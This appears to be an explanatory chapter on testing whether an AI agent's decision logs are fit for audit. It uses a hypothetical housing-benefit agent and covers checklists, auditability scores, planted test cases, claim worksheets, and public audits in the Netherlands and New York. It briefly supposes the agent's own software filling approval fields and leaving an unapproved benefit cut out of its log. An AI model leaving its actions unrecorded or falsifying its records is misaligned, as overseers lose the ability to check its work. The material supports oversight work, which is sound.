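The housing agency can show each reader a redacted view of its log without knowing whether the full log is fit for audit. An assessor can test this before an audit by checking the log against a list of features, calculating scores from its records, planting faults, or trying to settle a real claim.

| Method | Example for the housing log | What it can show | What it can't show |
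|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Look for a field naming the approver | That the log lacks a necessary feature | Whether the feature works in daily use |
| Scores | Count the share of cuts on record | How much evidence is missing | Whether the missing part matters |
| Planted faults | Give the agent a test household and look for the entry | Whether the log captures events of that kind | Whether it captures events nobody thought to plant |
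| Real claim | Check whether a caseworker approved every cut in March | Whether the records can answer that question | Whether they can answer a different one |

A checklist might take a day and a real claim several weeks, so it makes sense to start with the checklist.

### Checklists and the Dutch audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit introduced a framework of basic requirements for auditing the Dutch government's algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The government had no such list at the time. The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use, and only three met all the requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). The other six included the system that awarded housing benefit, a real counterpart to the agent in this example.

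Some of the failures would weaken any log. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so an auditor there couldn't say who could have edited an entry. Two organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly.

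A checklist is better at finding faults in a log than at ruling them out. If the housing log has no field for an approver, the assessor has found a fault and can stop there. If it does have the field, the assessor ticks the box, even though the field may be blank in half the entries or the agent's own software may fill it in. The survey that checked sixteen agent frameworks for tamper-evident records was also a checklist and had the same limit. The longer lists that may come from logging standards now in preparation won't remove this problem.

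### Five dimensions and a card

Nian and colleagues propose measuring how much usable evidence a log contains. They start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is whether it complied with a stated rule, $r$ is who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection for the record. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability. According to the paper, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any one of them is missing.

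The same paper turns the dimensions into an Auditability Card, a short public disclosure based on the model card. The card has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about missing records.

| Dimension | Main measures | Question on the card | Possible answer for the housing log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of required fields kept | Which relevant actions does the system record? | Every change to support, with both amounts |
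| Context | Share of phases recorded, and amount of work in the unrecorded ones | Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Proposals and approvals, but not retries |
| Checkable rules | Share of rules that the record can decide | Which rules can a machine check? | Approval and size of cut, but not fair treatment |
| Responsibility | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | What chain of responsibility is available? | The agent and the benefits office, but not the official |
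| Integrity | A level from no protection to signed entries | What protects the record from changes? | A signed hash chain, with checkpoints held by the auditor |
| None | None | What happens when records are missing? | The auditor can request bank statements |

To illustrate the measures for context, suppose the agent proposed cutting a household's support to 450 euros, a caseworker refused, the agent then proposed 480, and the caseworker approved. If the log holds only the second proposal and the approval, it covers two of the four phases. An outsider would see an ordinary approved cut and miss the refusal.

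The share of phases that a log covers can mislead. Nian and colleagues point out that a log covering 90% of phases might lack a phase with one step or a phase with 1,000. They therefore add a second measure, the gap burden, which totals the steps or the time in the unrecorded phases. Neither measure shows whether a missing phase never happened or the software failed to record it, unless the log marks where each phase starts and ends.

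Three further measures describe how convenient an audit would be: how long a violation goes undetected, how many links of the responsibility chain the auditor can recover on average, and how long it takes to verify the log's integrity. These don't affect whether a system counts as auditable.

The card is useful mainly because it makes an operator give definite answers. A buyer could learn in a minute from the paper's sample card, for the Aegis software, that Aegis records only part of the delegation chain and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. But the operator writes its own card, so somebody still has to check the answers.

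### When 90% isn't enough

Suppose an assessor examines 40 changes that the housing agent made to households' support in one week. The log has entries for 36 of them. To reconstruct a change, the assessor needs five fields: the household, the amount before, the amount after, the time and the outcome. On average, an entry contains four of these. The log holds enough information for the assessor to determine whether the agent followed six of its ten rules.

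The paper calls the share of actions recorded the action coverage rate (ACR). Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of required fields kept, calculated over the $n$ actions that have entries:

$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{required fields kept for action } i}{\text{required fields for action } i}$$

The structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) is the share of rules that the record can decide. The housing log's scores are

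$$\text{ACR} = \frac{36}{40} = 0.9 \qquad \text{RF} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8 \qquad \text{SPDR} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

An agency that advertised only the 90% would be accurate but would give a poor idea of what an auditor could do with the log. Suppose every entry omits the amount before the change, and the assessor can't recover it from earlier entries. The assessor then can't tell whether the agency followed its three rules on reductions (caseworker approval, senior approval and letters) or a fourth rule that no household may lose more than 200 euros at once. Recording the other four changes in the same format would raise the first score to 100% but leave the third at 60%.

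The problem doesn't show in the middle score either. A fidelity of 0.8 could equally come from 27 complete entries and nine that keep only one field each, which would let the assessor check reductions properly for most households. Fidelity also leaves out the four changes with no entry. When those are included, the log keeps 144 of the 200 required values, or 72%.

The scores depend on choices that an operator could exploit. The number 40 has to come from outside the log, for example from the payment system, because an assessor who counted only the log's own entries would get 36 out of 36. The agency could also raise the third score from 60% (6 out of 10) to 80% (16 out of 20) without improving the log, by adding ten trivial rules such as "every entry must have a number".

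Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable only if every main score meets its threshold. They don't average the scores, so an organisation can't use good coverage to offset undecidable rules. But they let each organisation set its own thresholds and offer no method for choosing them. The housing log, with 60% of its rules decidable, passes with a threshold of 0.5 for decidable rules if its other scores are high enough, but fails with 0.7. The agency should at least set the thresholds before calculating the scores, and publish the names of the four undecidable rules alongside the 60%.

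An average score can hide wide variation, as Zhao and colleagues found with CatchBench, their benchmark for methods of spotting AI agents with more permissions than their task needs. One method scored 0.654 out of 1 across 1,187 agent configurations, but its scores on the six sources they came from ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. Flagging every configuration would have scored 0.601, only 0.053 less than the method's overall score.

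### How good is the evidence for the framework?

The argument for the five dimensions is sensible, but the measurements support it less than they appear to. Nian and colleagues report 617 findings from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. About 64% concern tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these security weaknesses don't directly measure auditability, but they argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence.

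A tool's security and the quality of its log may often go together, but the connection is loose. An email tool could accept a dangerous address from the model and still log the email perfectly, while a secure tool could keep no log. Raw counts from such a scan can also mislead. When a later version of the same scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those came from permissions that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose.

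The other evidence concerns whether good records are feasible, and includes the short delay that Aegis adds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but this doesn't show that it keeps good records. The same research group built all the tools involved. It hasn't measured all five dimensions on one deployed system, or carried an audit there from records to verdict. It also hasn't tested whether auditors reach more accurate verdicts from logs with higher scores, so for now the card's questions are more useful than the numbers.

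### Planting events and looking for them

An assessor who creates an event knows what the log should contain. The housing assessor could set up 60 invented households, give the agent their payslips, and look for the 60 decisions in the log. The assessor could also arrange for some payslips to lead to cuts that a caseworker has agreed to refuse, to test whether the log keeps refusals.

If all 60 decisions appear, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 5% of such decisions, because a log that missed 5% would capture all 60 with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. This holds only if the invented households resemble real ones and the people who run the log can't recognise them. Even if all 60 appear, the log may still miss changes that the agent makes by a route the assessor didn't try.

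Planting alterations, as in the experiment with coding agents, instead tests whether the checks on a log catch tampering. A thorough assessment would include both kinds of test.

State auditors in New York ran a similar test on a public complaints system. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to obtain a bias audit of it every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints.

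The New York State Comptroller, who also audits city agencies, published an audit of this enforcement in December 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the system didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

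The department had received very few complaints. Given the results of the test calls, that low number is almost no evidence that employers were complying, although the calls can't show how many real complaints were misdirected. The department still told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and it declined their recommendation to research why complaints were so rare.

### Fixing a claim before opening the records

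The most demanding test is to pick an important claim and try to settle it from the log. Zhao and colleagues provide a claim-check worksheet for this. The assessor fills in every field down to the decision rule before reading any records. For the housing agency, a completed worksheet might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A caseworker confirms every reduction" |
| Policy and version | Approval rule in force in March: a caseworker approves the household and new amount before the cut takes effect |
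| Actions and period | Every reduction by the housing agent from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and writers | Decision log (the agent's software), approval register (a separate team), payment log (another department) |
| Decision rule | One proven unapproved cut contradicts the claim. Support needs a complete payment log and an approval for every cut in it. Anything else is undecidable |
| Result | Contradicted by the cut for household 20958 |
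| Gaps and next steps | Find out why the decision log lacks this cut, and have the payment system check for an approval before it pays |
| Out of reach | Whether the caseworkers read the files |

Recording the test in a worksheet first makes it harder to change the test after seeing the result. After the assessor found the cut for household 20958, the agency might say that its claim covered only the cuts in the decision log, or that a click in the agent's interface was sufficient approval. Anyone could see from the completed worksheet that the agency had agreed to a different test.

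The worksheet doesn't stop an operator from choosing an easy claim. The rewritten claim in the paper's email example leaves out emails without attachments, and an operator could narrow a claim further until it was certain to pass. The worksheet does put the original claim beside the narrower one, so a published result should always include both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that buyers use the same approach when a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", by asking which record of the agent's actions the agent doesn't write.

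The method adapts established assurance practice, in which an independent practitioner checks someone else's statement against agreed criteria. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for this work outside the audit of past financial statements. Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. On the worksheet, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. If the housing agency refused to release its payment log, the assessor would know before starting that the claim could not receive a verdict of "supported".

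A second standard, ISA 315, concerns the risk of errors in financial statements. It distinguishes occurrence from completeness, and the housing auditor tested both by matching the decision log with the payment system in both directions.

Zhao and colleagues leave out some parts of professional assurance, including sampling, the auditor's independence and materiality (whether an error is large enough to affect a reader's judgement). Under their decision rule, one unapproved cut contradicts the claim just as much as 200 would. A financial auditor might consider one in 300 too small to matter, but it would matter to the household affected. The assessor should therefore report the number of exceptions along with the verdict.

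The researchers acknowledge that their method is still untested and propose a test that starts with a complete set of records containing known violations. The testers would delete fields, whole entries or the independent record, and sign the shortened log again so that it looked intact. They would time each check and count how often people using the worksheet reached the correct verdict, how often they correctly answered "undecidable", and how often they wrongly found a violation. The proposal doesn't mention a comparison group of assessors who judge the same records in their usual way. Without one, a good result wouldn't show that the worksheet had helped.

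### Systems that nobody has listed

Public auditors often can't even ask for a system's log, because nobody has told them the system exists.

In October 2024, the Dutch audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that only 5% of them were in the official register of algorithms, so a newspaper that relied on the register would have missed nearly all of them. It also reports that agencies hadn't properly assessed the risks of about half the systems.

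In April 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of AI in the state's agencies. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the state's brief AI policy came without clear guidance, means of enforcement or a list of the systems in use. According to Government Technology, the audit covered four agencies, including the prison service and the Department of Motor Vehicles, from January 2019 to November 2024.

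In 2026, the Comptroller followed up on 2023 recommendations to New York City. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes modest progress. By April, the city had published preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing the risks of its tools, but it still lacked a complete inventory and a formal process for handling public concerns about AI. Agencies reported their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary.

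The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That can be true even if the inventory is incomplete. To find out how incomplete it is, an auditor could compare it with a record that the agencies' AI teams don't write, such as the city's payments to software companies. This comparison would reveal paid systems missing from the inventory, but not free tools or software that staff wrote themselves.

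These audits dealt mainly with inventories, access controls, risk assessments and complaint records. They are good evidence of how hard it can be to get as far as testing a decision log, but not of the logs' quality. They also come from only two places, so other governments may keep better or worse records.

### Who appoints and pays the assessor

Local Law 144 defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", but the employer hires the auditor. Because the law requires a new audit every year, an auditor who reports a result the employer dislikes risks losing the next contract. Even if auditors are honest, an employer can look for one whose standards suit it.

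A public authority can correct for this if it checks the audits carefully. The city's department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including some concerning the auditor's independence. They also found that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits, so both have an interest in stressing the risk of penalties. However, their figures agree.

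The Comptroller and the Netherlands Court of Audit choose what to examine and don't depend on fees from the agencies they audit. That makes it easier to publish unwelcome findings, though the agencies may still ignore them. New York's department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it didn't commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations. The Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the reactions of the Dutch police and migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the government's promise to fix the problems.

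An assessor's independence depends on more than who pays. OpenAI didn't pay the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it set the period they could examine and had to approve their questions. A paid assessor with full access and the right to publish can tell the public more than an unpaid one with a narrow brief.

A national audit office could reasonably choose the housing agency's assessor and the claims to test. The agency could still pay for the assessment through a common fund, as long as a critical report didn't affect the assessor's fee or next appointment. The assessor would need a right to see the decision log, the payment log and the approval register, and the agency shouldn't be able to veto the findings. This would cost more than letting the agency hire its own auditor, and an audit office with few technical staff might choose badly.
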